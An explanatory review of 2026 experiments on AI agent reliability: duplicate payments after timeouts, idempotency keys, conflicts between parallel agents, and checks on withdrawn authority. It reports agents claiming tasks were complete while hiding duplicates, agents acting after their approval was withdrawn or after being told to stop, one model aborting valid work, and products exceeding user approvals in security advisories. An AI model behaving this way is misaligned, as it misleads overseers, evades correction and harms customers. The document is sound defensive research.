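Frontier models did well after a lost acknowledgement because they nearly always checked for a record of the action before trying again. Checking failed when the commit was late, because the record did not exist yet. In 297 of the late-commit runs, the agent resent the request within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those 297 ended in a duplicate.

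Agents that waited longer did no better. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these involved services whose records lag behind events. In LIMBO, for example, a late request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it, and an email can then take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, so it may not be visible for three and a half minutes. An agent that gets a timeout, waits the documented two minutes and checks the folder will not find the email.

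Redelivery rates barely differed between models because the agent receives no error to react to. Late-commit rates varied more, from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.7. In one recorded run, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator about a missing post instead of publishing it again.

Asking for help was often the better choice. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, frontier models asked the operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could look up past actions, they relied on what they found and duplicated the action in about 30% of runs. But LIMBO's operator always knew the true state of every failed request, whereas a real on-call engineer may see no more of a bank's systems than the agent does.

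The results also depend on the instructions. When Li removed the sentence asking for exactly one of each action, which many real mandates lack, duplicates under late commits rose from 58% to 71% across six models.

Agents rarely reported the duplicates they caused. The main experiment had 1,279 runs that contained a duplicate. The agent declared the task completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. An orchestrator that relies on final reports would miss most duplicates.

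### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that when a request can take effect after it times out, checking cannot prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on the delay. The proof concerns an action that does harm if repeated, at a service that does not recognise repeats. The agent's request times out at time 0 and either never takes effect or takes effect δ seconds later. The service's records may lag by up to λ seconds.

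1. Suppose the agent's method always completes the task within T seconds if the first request was lost. The only way to complete it is to send the request again, so the agent does this by time T.
2. If the first request is merely late, it leaves no visible trace until δ + λ.
3. Let δ be greater than T + λ. Until it resends, the agent gets the same answers whether the request was lost or late. It therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and resends.
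4. The original request then takes effect at δ, so the action has happened twice.

If a refund agent always decides within ten minutes whether to resend a request, it will cause a second refund when the original arrives too late to appear in the records by then. The agent could avoid this by never resending, but then it could not guarantee that the refund is eventually made (liveness).

A known maximum delay resolves the conflict. If no request can take longer than Δ seconds, the agent can wait Δ + λ and then check, because by then the records are conclusive. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

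Checking still prevents many duplicates caused by other faults. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put a layer of software, called a wrapper, around an agent's actions. After an unclear result, it checks whether the intended change is present and retries only if it is missing. One of the two test tasks was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, agents caused duplicates in 72% of runs without the wrapper and 20% with it. The other task, recording an invoice, gave similar figures.

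The agents without the wrapper were told to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit for an agent that already checks. Each combination of task, fault level and method also had only 25 runs. In a separate test of the wrapper's parts, a version that checked but never retried produced duplicates in 20% of runs, against 28% for the full wrapper, which can recover a lost request by retrying but risks duplicating it.

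Retries are more dangerous when software below the model makes them, because the model can't first check whether the action has already happened. Some client libraries, for example, resend requests automatically after a timeout. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

A safety layer can also make an agent less careful. Li tested one that told the model the layer would check before allowing any identical retry. With this layer, under late commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The layer's check could not detect requests in flight either.

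### How idempotency keys work

An agent that uses an idempotency key doesn't have to work out what happened to the first request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the usual procedure.

1. The client creates a key and sends it with the request. Stripe suggests a long random string.
2. The service carries out the request and stores the key with the request's details and the result.
3. If a second request arrives with the same key and the same details, the service returns the stored result without acting again.
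4. If the key is the same but the details differ, the service returns an error.

If the second request arrives while the first is still running, Stripe may reject it without storing a result, and the client can retry later.

Li's second proof shows that these keys are enough if the service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. The agent resends the request with the same key until the service confirms the action, so at least one copy takes effect. At most one does, because every copy carries that key, including any still in flight or duplicated by the network. If a batch stops halfway, the service must also resume it where it left off.

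In LIMBO's original version, only billing and one social platform accepted keys. Li then changed the services so that every action that would be harmful if repeated accepted a key. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% under late commits and from 74% to 7% under redelivery.

The remaining failures came from how agents used the keys. Under late commits, agents retried a request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both produced duplicates.

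Li also compared keys with waiting. In this test, the late request took effect after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours, and the agent could not know how long the delay would be.

| Method | Runs in which every action happened exactly once | Average simulated time per run |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
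| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys available, and software attaches them | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

An hour's wait outlasted the delay in only 82% of cases. The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail if some requests take longer. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked in 99% of runs, slightly more often than keys did. Waiting is therefore a good method for a service with a short, known limit on delays.

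### What keys leave unsolved

A service does not keep keys forever. Stripe may delete them once they are 24 hours old, after which it treats a request with the same key as new. Sharma (2026) tested the effect of key expiry in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* by stopping and restarting a program that sends payments to a simulated provider. The restarted program repeated a payment with its original key. The provider charged the customer again if the key had expired, but not in a matched test where it kept the key.

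The service must therefore store a key for longer than the longest possible gap between the first and last attempts. This gap can exceed the outage that causes it. In one of Sharma's examples, a 45-minute outage could delay a repeated payment by about an hour and a half because the restarted program also had to work through a backlog. The gap could be much longer for an agent that times out on Friday evening and is resumed by an orchestrator on Monday morning. By then, even the correct key may no longer prevent a second refund.

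Preventing a duplicate also does not show whether the first attempt worked. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested software for running agents that combined keys with a lasting record of each action. It produced no repeated effects in 200 simulated crashes and replays, compared with 117 for each of three simpler designs. Xu then switched off the step that, after a crash, queries the service about what happened. There were still no duplicates, but the software could not establish the outcome in any of the 100 cases where a crash followed a completed action.

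In Xu's design, the software marks an unfinished action as ambiguous and does not send it again. Li's method of resending the action with the same key can show whether the first attempt went through, because the service replies with the original result. This works only while the service still stores the key.

Many services do not accept keys. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool declare that repeating a call is safe. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that this declaration does not supply a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) identifies a checkout protocol that requires a key over its ordinary web interface but leaves it optional over MCP. In a formal model of that protocol, replaying a purchase without a key could repeat the payment and the order.

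### Whether models reuse the right key

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether a model chooses the right key when it can see two. In each test, run in October 2026, the model made a single decision after a timeout in one of four software tasks, such as publishing a release. The prompt contained the original request's key, a note that the service would merge repeated requests with that key, and a warning that the first request might still take effect even though a lookup showed nothing. The safe way to finish the task was to retry with the original key.

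Liu and colleagues then added a line showing a second key, which offered no protection. When the line called the second key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the line called it a "Candidate recovery key", the model reused the valid key in only 10 of 40, sent the wrong key in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. Other wordings gave a similar contrast, with 113 of 120 decisions correct for neutral descriptions and 27 of 120 for those that suggested recovery.

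Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time, so the weakness is not universal. The tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made mistakes more likely. Even so, an agent that takes over another's task may find several keys in a shared log, and a misleading label could cause it to choose the wrong one.

Models may also fail to recognise that they are repeating an action. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated apps. Sometimes a program failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent wrote a new version. These failures arose naturally from mistakes in the agents' code. Of 143 cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery, 20 of which involved duplicate actions. After weighting to represent the wider collection of runs, about a quarter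 of cases were harmful. Most of the cases came from a shopping app and a few older or smaller models.

In a follow-up with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked a small model to label each action with an identifier so the software could block repeats. This did not detectably help. Harmful recoveries occurred in 6 cases without identifiers and in 5 to 7 when the software enforced them. The model often gave the same action a new identifier when it rewrote the code.

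Li's agents kept their keys far more consistently than the small model did. They used stronger models and usually had to repeat only a single request, whereas the small model had to match actions across two versions of a program. Matching actions this way is closer to a handover, in which a new agent plans the work from scratch. This is another reason for software outside the model to supply the key.

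### From one agent to several

These experiments test one agent at a time, so conclusions about several agents are inferred from how the mechanisms work.

Li's first proof applies directly to two agents, because it depends only on what the sender of the second request can observe. If one agent has sent a $400 refund that is still in flight and its replacement checks the bank's records, the replacement finds the same empty list the first agent would have found. The replacement may also be less cautious, since it never received the timeout that would have indicated an earlier attempt. The 56% duplicate rate does not apply to two agents, however, because their rate would depend on how often one takes over while the other's request is in flight.

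Waiting is less reliable with two agents. If the bank handles every request within two minutes, a single agent can wait two minutes after its own request and then check. A replacement agent would have to know when the old agent sent its last request. If the old agent is still running, it could send another after the wait. Waiting helps only once something prevents the old agent from sending new requests.

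Keys can fail too if they depend on which agent sends the request. Mansoor and colleagues give this formula for their wrapper's key:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function turns its input into a short code, and different inputs almost always produce different codes. The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the period in which the action falls, such as a particular five minutes. The wrapper sends the same key with every attempt at an action. This works for one agent that keeps running.

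Suppose "refund-agent-1" sends the $400 refund and then stops responding, so the orchestrator gives the task to "refund-agent-2". Even if the second agent sends an identical request within the same five minutes, the key is different because it depends on the agent's name. The bank has no record of the new key, so it pays another $400.

Leaving out the agent's name would not be enough. An orchestrator may take several minutes to replace a silent agent, so the timestamp could differ. The second agent might also word the payment's description differently, which would change the payload.

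A key based only on the content of the request can also block repeated actions that a task requires. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that such keys would have matched 96 of the 113 duplicated actions in their harmful cases, but also at least 250 actions that the tasks required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it. Similarly, if a firm owes a customer two separate refunds of $400, a key made from the amount and the customer's name would block the second.

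The key must therefore identify the intended effect, such as "first refund for order 1182". The table compares the alternatives for a bank that keeps every key permanently.

| What the key is made from | A second agent repeats the refund | The customer is owed two refunds of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| A new random string for each attempt | The bank pays again. | The bank pays both. |
| The agent's name, the request and the time | The bank pays again. | The bank pays both only if the times or agents differ. |
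| The content of the request | The bank pays once if the content is identical. | The bank pays only one. |
| The intended effect | The bank pays once. | The bank pays both, because each has its own key. |

A random string also works if software creates it once for the intended refund and gives it to every agent working on that refund. Stripe's advice to use random keys is therefore compatible with this rule, as long as the key remains available after the agent that first used it stops.

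*Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking workflows that AI systems generate, includes an example of the same principle. An agent proposes a second charge for a hotel deposit and changes only the key meant for the payment provider. The system refuses the charge or refers it for review because both proposals concern the same deposit.

The two requests must also reach the same record of keys. Whop, an online marketplace, keeps a separate set of keys for each authenticated caller, according to its documentation. If two agents log in with different credentials, Whop will not recognise their requests as duplicates, even if they use the same key. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a similar limit in SoundGate, a control layer that recognises a repeated key only within one run. An orchestrator that starts a replacement as a new run could therefore get a second payment through with the original key.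 SoundGate allows this reuse by design, so that each program can choose keys without coordinating with every other.

Even when the agents share a key correctly, the bank cannot tell from it which agent has the current instructions. If the firm has cut the refund from $400 to $150 and the old agent's request arrives first, the bank pays $400. It then rejects the corrected request, which has the same key but different details. Preventing this still requires a fencing token.

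## Experiments on agents changing the same state in parallel

Two agents can produce a wrong result even if neither has repeated an action or been replaced. In the canary failure, for example, one agent repaired faulty services on a Kubernetes cluster while another copied one of those services. Lyu and colleagues recorded the failure in June 2026 while developing CoAgent, software that lets several agents work on one live system in parallel.

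Three services needed repair. The table compares the recorded run with what would have happened if one agent had finished before the other started.

| Order of work | What the repair agent finds | Version the canary agent copies | Canary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair first | Three faulty services | Good | Good |
| Canary first | Three faulty services and a faulty canary | Faulty | Good, after the repair |
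| In parallel, as recorded | Three faulty services | Faulty | Faulty |

The repair agent could still have caught the problem, because its closing check listed the new canary. But it decided the canary was not part of the incident. The canary was not yet serving traffic, so no alarm went off. The fault would have surfaced only when the next release sent live users to the canary.

### Why separate writes do not prevent conflicts

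A common precaution is to have each agent change different things. Claude Code, for example, tells teams of agents to work on separate sets of files. This precaution would not have prevented the canary failure, because the agents already changed different things and the conflict came from what each had read.

Predicting what each agent will need to change is also hard. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a change to Django, a web framework. The plan gave each agent its own part of the code, but two agents edited the same test file, and one relied on a value that an earlier task had deleted. Running the tasks in parallel took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but produced broken code. The planner then studied the failed run and added the missing dependencies. The new plan worked but took only about 19% less time than running the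 tasks one by one, which suggests that much of the first run's time saving had come from ignoring dependencies.

Another approach is to check the planned changes before any agent starts writing. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested this on 30 pairs of programming tasks, half of which were known to conflict. On the conflicting pairs, agents working in parallel completed both tasks in 6.7% of runs, compared with 60% when a cautious checker decided which tasks could overlap. But the checker made the agents take turns in 96.7% of all runs, including most runs of the pairs that did not conflict, and did no better than making them always take turns.

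A more selective checker allowed more parallel work, but it stopped 46 of 90 runs because an agent tried to change code outside its declared area. In 45 of those runs, the declared area was in the right file but not the right part of it.

### Serializability

In databases, a parallel run is *serializable* if its outcome matches that of running the programs one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues apply this standard to agents, requiring that each agent read what it would have read in that order and that the final state be the same.

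One way to check a run is to draw an arrow between two agents whenever both use the same item and at least one of them changes it. The arrow points from the agent that used the item first to the other. The canary run has two arrows:

- The repair agent listed the services before the canary agent added one, so the repair agent must come before the canary agent.
- The canary agent read a service's version before the repair agent changed it, so the canary agent must come before the repair agent.

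The arrows form a loop, so no order satisfies both. A run without a loop is always serializable. A loop does not always mean a wrong result, but this result was wrong because neither order would have left a faulty canary.

Serializability does not prevent duplicate actions. Suppose a firm gives two agents the same mandate to refund a customer $400. One pays and finishes, and then the other pays without checking. The agents ran one at a time, so the run is serializable, but the customer receives $800. The firm still needs to use an idempotency key or give only one agent the authority to pay.

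Mraz and colleagues consider serializability unsuitable for agents, whose tasks are long and often contain subtasks. They propose different rules for different resources and let agents repair some conflicts afterwards. Later repair makes sense for a draft or code, but an agent cannot repair a payment in the same way.

### Locking and optimistic control

The two classic ways to make a run serializable are locking and optimistic control.

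*Two-phase locking* requires a program to take a shared lock before reading an item and an exclusive lock before changing it. Several programs can hold shared locks on the same item, but while one holds an exclusive lock, no other program can hold a lock on it. In the version Lyu and colleagues use, a program keeps its locks until it finishes.

*Optimistic concurrency control* lets programs work without locks and keeps each program's changes in a private buffer. When a program finishes, the system checks whether any data the program read has since changed. If not, it publishes the buffered changes. Otherwise, it discards them and the program starts again.

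Both methods work well for database operations that take milliseconds. But when an agent reasons for minutes, its locks hold up other agents, and a restart wastes all that reasoning. Agents also tend to read far more than they use, for example by listing everything on a cluster, so there are more items to lock and more that can go out of date. Optimistic control also needs a private buffer for unfinished changes, which a live cluster doesn't offer.

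*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lock held only during each tool call leaves the data unprotected while the agent plans its next step. Locking the whole workflow covers that gap but also holds up unrelated work. Cursor's agents similarly spent most of their time waiting for locks. Locking also fails if the software lets an agent release another agent's lock.

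On the canary task, running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds. With locking, the agents soon reached a *deadlock*, in which each held a shared lock on something the other wanted to change and neither could continue. The software cancelled and restarted the canary agent's work, and the run took 53.1 seconds. With optimistic control, the canary agent lost about 32 seconds of work and the run took 63.7 seconds. Both methods produced a correct canary, but more slowly than running the agents one after the other.

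### Results on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten workloads, five involving office tasks and five involving cluster repairs. In each workload, they took one task from an existing benchmark and wrote a second task to conflict with it. They ran ten trials of each method per workload, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A trial passed if its result matched the result of running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

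| Method | Correctness | Speed relative to one at a time | Tokens relative to one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% of trials passed | About 1.5 times | About the same |
| Two-phase locking | Much better than no coordination | 1.04 times | Substantially more |
| Optimistic control | Much better than no coordination | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of running one at a time | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

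Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts. CoAgent achieved most of the possible speedup, since even uncoordinated agents were only about 1.5 times as fast as agents taking turns.

Every workload was designed to produce a conflict, so the 13% figure does not mean that parallel agents usually fail. The tests also used only two agents at a time and one fairly cheap model.

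Optimistic control can use far fewer tokens on other tasks. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested a variant called serializable snapshot isolation. It added about 8% to token use on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks differed too much from those in CoAgent's tests for a direct comparison, but optimistic control may be enough for a firm whose agents rarely conflict or whose tasks are quick to redo.

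### How CoAgent repairs conflicts

CoAgent relies on the fact that a language model can often correct part of its work without starting again.

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent gives each one a place in a fixed order. The final result must match what they would have produced by running in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it changes by agents earlier in the order and hides changes by later ones. Where possible, it does this using saved copies or recorded results.
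3. An agent's changes take effect immediately, but each tool first saves what it would need to undo them. If an earlier agent's change arrives after a later agent's, CoAgent can undo the later change and reapply both in the right order.
4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice with the new value. The later agent decides whether its work is affected and repairs only the affected part.

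In CoAgent's run of the canary task, the repair agent came first in the order. When it corrected the version that the canary agent had copied, CoAgent notified the canary agent, which read the version again and updated the canary with one command. The update was complete 6.4 seconds after the correction. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, only one second longer than the uncoordinated run, and the canary ended on the good version.

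Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's assumptions. Suppose x and y both start at 16, and one agent must set x to half of y while another must set y to half of x. The first agent sets x to 8, so the second sets y to 4. If the first agent then received a notice, it would set x to 2, and the two would keep updating forever. With one-way notices, the agents stop at x = 8 and y = 4, the same result as running them in order.

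### Payments and other irreversible actions

CoAgent's undo steps cannot recall an email or reverse a payment, so developers must register the tools for such actions as irreversible. CoAgent will not run these tools until every agent earlier in the order has *committed*, meaning it has finished its work and dealt with any notices. CoAgent then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed.

This rule matters most for a principal whose agents handle money. Suppose one agent checks which goods a customer returned while another, later in the order, prepares a $400 refund. The first agent finds that the customer returned only part of the purchase and lowers the refund to $150. The rule ensures that the second agent receives notice of the change before it can pay; otherwise, it might already have paid the $400 when the notice arrived.

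The rule delays the refund, and the delay could be long if the first agent gets stuck. An orchestrator could remove the stuck agent from the sequence, but it would again have to guess whether an agent that had stopped responding had failed. The rule also gives no protection if a developer mistakenly registers a payment tool as reversible.

Mohammadi and colleagues use a similar rule in Atomix, which holds irreversible actions until the work they belong to is ready to commit. In a test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 valid ones. This is good evidence that holding an action back works when the software has classified it correctly.

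### Whether agents judge notices correctly

CoAgent guarantees a serializable result only if agents respond correctly to notices. In 5 of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it affected its task. With so few trials, the true rate for these workloads could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. It could also rise with longer tasks. For example, if an agent had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notice, it would misjudge at least one of ten notices about 40% of the time.

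An error rate of 5% may be acceptable for code that someone will test before release, but it is high for payments. Making a payment wait ensures that the agent has received the relevant notices from earlier agents, but not that it understands them. An agent that wrongly dismissed the notice about the $150 refund could still pay $400 once CoAgent allowed it to proceed.

Other experiments suggest that 5% is not a worst case. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) had GPT-5.5 write code that used a Django function while a prepared change altered how that function worked. Without a notice, the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, although Git merged the changes without reporting a conflict. With an accurate description of the change, the combined code worked in 89 of 108 runs, or 82%. These notices fully described a finished change, so notices about work still in progress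 might help less.

The content and timing of a notice also matter. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026), one agent changed a price field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that used the field. Every run failed when agents received no warning or only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. When agents received the exact change before starting, with instructions to use the new field, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3 of 5. The successful runs also had a planned merge order, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording. CoAgent's notices identify the item and give its new value, which is closer to the specific instructions than to the vague warning.

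Software can take over some of this judgement if developers state in advance what must remain true. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from CoAgent, gives the example of an £80 refund awaiting approval under a £100 limit. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can still go ahead. If it falls to £50, or another worker has already issued the refund, the software blocks the payment. If the product turns out not to be defective, the agent must reconsider. A check that only detects whether the data has changed would treat all these cases alike.

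The ATR software gave the expected answer in all 210,000 test runs, but these repeated only 15 cases and used no language model. The developers wrote both the conditions and the expected answers, so the test does not show whether they would think of every condition that matters in a real firm. The payment service must also check the conditions and pay in one indivisible step, or another worker could issue the refund in between.

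When money is involved, explicit conditions like these are safer than a model's judgement alone. The model can still help revise a plan after the software blocks it.

### Coordination failures as concurrency failures

In a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control. In one example, an agent sends a plan to the others and a second agent corrects it, but a third starts work before the correction arrives. Clearer messages would not help, because the third agent acts on an outdated plan. Yang and colleagues expect the problem to persist even with better models, since conflicts become more likely as the number of agents grows.

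*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested two ways for a manager agent to divide programming projects among other agents. In one, each agent worked in its own copy of the code, and the manager merged finished changes. In the other, the agents shared one copy, and the manager assigned them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. The table shows the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two benchmarks, one for reproducing research papers and one for writing Python libraries.

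| Arrangement | Research papers | Python libraries |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents sharing a workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents in separate workspaces | 63.3% | 59.1% |

On the research papers, several agents sharing a workspace did worse than one agent, while separate workspaces raised the score. This supports the view that the way agents share work affects the result, even with the same model. But Geng and Neubig measured the quality of the finished work, not the number of conflicts, so the scores do not show how much of the difference came from agents interfering with each other. Using separate workspaces for the research tasks also took longer than using one agent and cost roughly twice as much.

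Separate workspaces suit code because agents can test and merge their changes before anyone relies on them. Separate workspaces would not have prevented the canary failure, because a live cluster can't be copied for each agent and merged later.

The position paper's other figures are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute 37.2% of failures in the Silo-Bench benchmark to agents submitting answers too early, and another 29.9% to agents failing to agree. They trace the early answers to missing synchronisation and the disagreements to conflicting states. But an agent may also submit too early because it wrongly thinks it has finished, and agents with identical information can still disagree.

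Their use of the MAST audit has the same problem. According to Khan, such classifications largely omit concurrency failures because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data.

A better test is to run the same agents on the same tasks one at a time. If a failure disappears, concurrency probably contributed to it, and if it remains, it has another cause. Lyu and colleagues made this comparison, so their results are stronger evidence than a relabelled list of failures. But they chose tasks that would conflict, so their results show that concurrency can cause failures but don't measure what share of ordinary failures it causes.

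Such failures may be much rarer in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues also had agents carry out 417 pairs of related changes taken from Django's history, and only one of 834 runs failed because the changes were combined. An earlier version of the analysis found many more failures, but most came from faulty grading, such as testing the combined code more thoroughly than each change alone. The low figure probably understates the problem, because people had already reviewed the original changes and may have made them compatible. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend collecting records of agents' parallel work before anyone reviews or repairs it.

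## Experiments on lost and contested authority

An agent can lose its authority partway through a task, even if the data it is working on has not changed. Suppose a manager approves the $400 refund, and the agent reads the approval and starts preparing the payment. The manager then withdraws the approval. The order record still shows the same goods, price and version number, so a check for outdated data finds nothing wrong and the refund goes out.

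Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the service checks authority at the moment an action takes effect. The agent must present one complete justification, which can have up to five parts:

- an approval that nobody has withdrawn
- the facts the approval depended on, such as the order's version, which must not have changed
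- any earlier steps the action needs, which must be finished
- a match between the approval and the exact action, including its amount and recipient
- a run or branch of the work that may still act.

An agent that its orchestrator has replaced would fail on the last part, even with a valid approval.

### Current facts that do not add up to an approval

All the parts must belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a ticket that changes while approvals are outstanding.

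1. A manager gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket, which is at version 7.
2. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version.
3. The manager withdraws approval 4.
4. An agent presents approval 3 together with evidence, collected for approval 4, that the ticket is at version 8.

Both items are current, because approval 3 still stands and the ticket is at version 8. But approval 3 was for version 7, and no current approval covers a change to version 8. A service that checks each item separately would accept the request. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, gives every justification its own identifier and rejects evidence with mixed identifiers. A machine-checked proof shows that this works if the services that issue the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier.

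Mixed evidence appeared only in cases built for the study, but it could plausibly arise after a handover if a replacement agent collected its evidence from a shared log.

A replacement agent can also inherit an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) points out that refreshing an agent's memory does not update a decision based on the old contents. It describes Planfence, software that records which versions of the data a plan used, including those an earlier agent read, and checks them when the action is ready.

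### Seventeen security advisories

Santos-Grueiro looked for such failures in real products by searching security advisories, the notices developers publish about vulnerabilities they have fixed. Seventeen advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code each described an action that went beyond its approval.

In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if the script had changed since. In another case, a queued action still ran after the operator had tightened the policy.

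In the other 12 cases, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover. Cursor showed users a command without its full arguments. Claude Code could install the newest code from a branch instead of the exact plugin version the user had approved. Checking whether the approval was still valid would not have helped, because the approval was valid but covered a different action.

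The advisories document both kinds of fault in deployed products, but not how often the faults caused harm. Of the 17 advisories, 13 concern OpenClaw, which may partly reflect how many advisories its developers publish.

### Telling the agent

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop when their authority changes. Five models each carried out 18 small tasks on simulated services, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test software withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a factual notice, and some could look up the current status with a tool. The table shows the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

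| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

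Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests, so its figures describe a selected group of runs.

The numbers without a signal are high partly because of the experiment's design, since the agent could not discover the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but GPT still completed 8 of them without authority and Gemma completed 13.

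The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT used it in nearly every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in a third of runs and improved much less. Notices worked better because the agent received them without having to check, but they could still come too late. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive.

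Warnings can also make agents too cautious. In a simpler test, the software showed each model whether its authority was still valid, and the model could only go ahead or abort. GPT went ahead in 4 of the 215 cases with a warning, and Qwen went ahead in 207. But GPT also aborted all 54 valid cases because it required a further check that the test did not allow.

Older models were much worse at obeying an instruction to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) told agents to stop while they were checking a server's health. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. They did not mention the instruction when it appeared in the output of a command, and although they acknowledged it every time it appeared as a message in the conversation, they then ran about 2.5 more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs.

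The newer models' better results do not prove that the problem is solved, because the two experiments differed. Santos-Grueiro's agents had the rule in their instructions from the start, while Munirathinam's learned of the order to stop only after starting a task. The tasks were also different.

An orchestrator can't rely on task success to reveal these failures either. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the established benchmark τ-bench and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma completed the tasks in all 12 runs despite having lost permission. Every run received full marks because the benchmark's official scoring compares only the final state of the database.

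### Refusing the action

The program around a model can refuse to continue regardless of what the agent notices. When Munirathinam had the program end the run on receiving the stop signal, all 120 runs stopped, as the design guaranteed, compared with 23% when the program left the decision to the agent.

The timing of the check matters as much as its content. Santos-Grueiro tested five arrangements in which one service held approvals and another held tickets. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed.

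| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The change goes through. | The change goes through. |
| The ticket service checks the ticket's version. | The change goes through. | The change goes through. |
| The agent's software checks both services again. | Refused | The change goes through. |
| A separate step checks both services before the write. | Refused | The change goes through. |
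| The ticket service requires a single-use reservation. | Refused | Refused |

Each combination gave the same result in all 15 of its runs. Every arrangement also let valid changes through, including a change covered by a second approval after the manager had withdrawn the first.

Checking again fails for the same reason as checking a lease just before acting. The reservation deals with this in three steps.

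1. The approval service confirms that the justification is complete and current.
2. It issues a reservation for that exact change, with an expiry time and a number that nobody can use twice.
3. The ticket service uses up the reservation and makes the change in one indivisible step.

If the manager withdraws the approval before step 2, the agent gets no reservation, but a withdrawal after step 2 has no effect until the reservation expires. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that was valid until time 12. The manager withdrew approval at time 11, and the ticket service would still have made the change at time 12. A reservation is a short lease on the approval. A principal who needs withdrawal to take effect immediately would need the approval and ticket services to coordinate each change.

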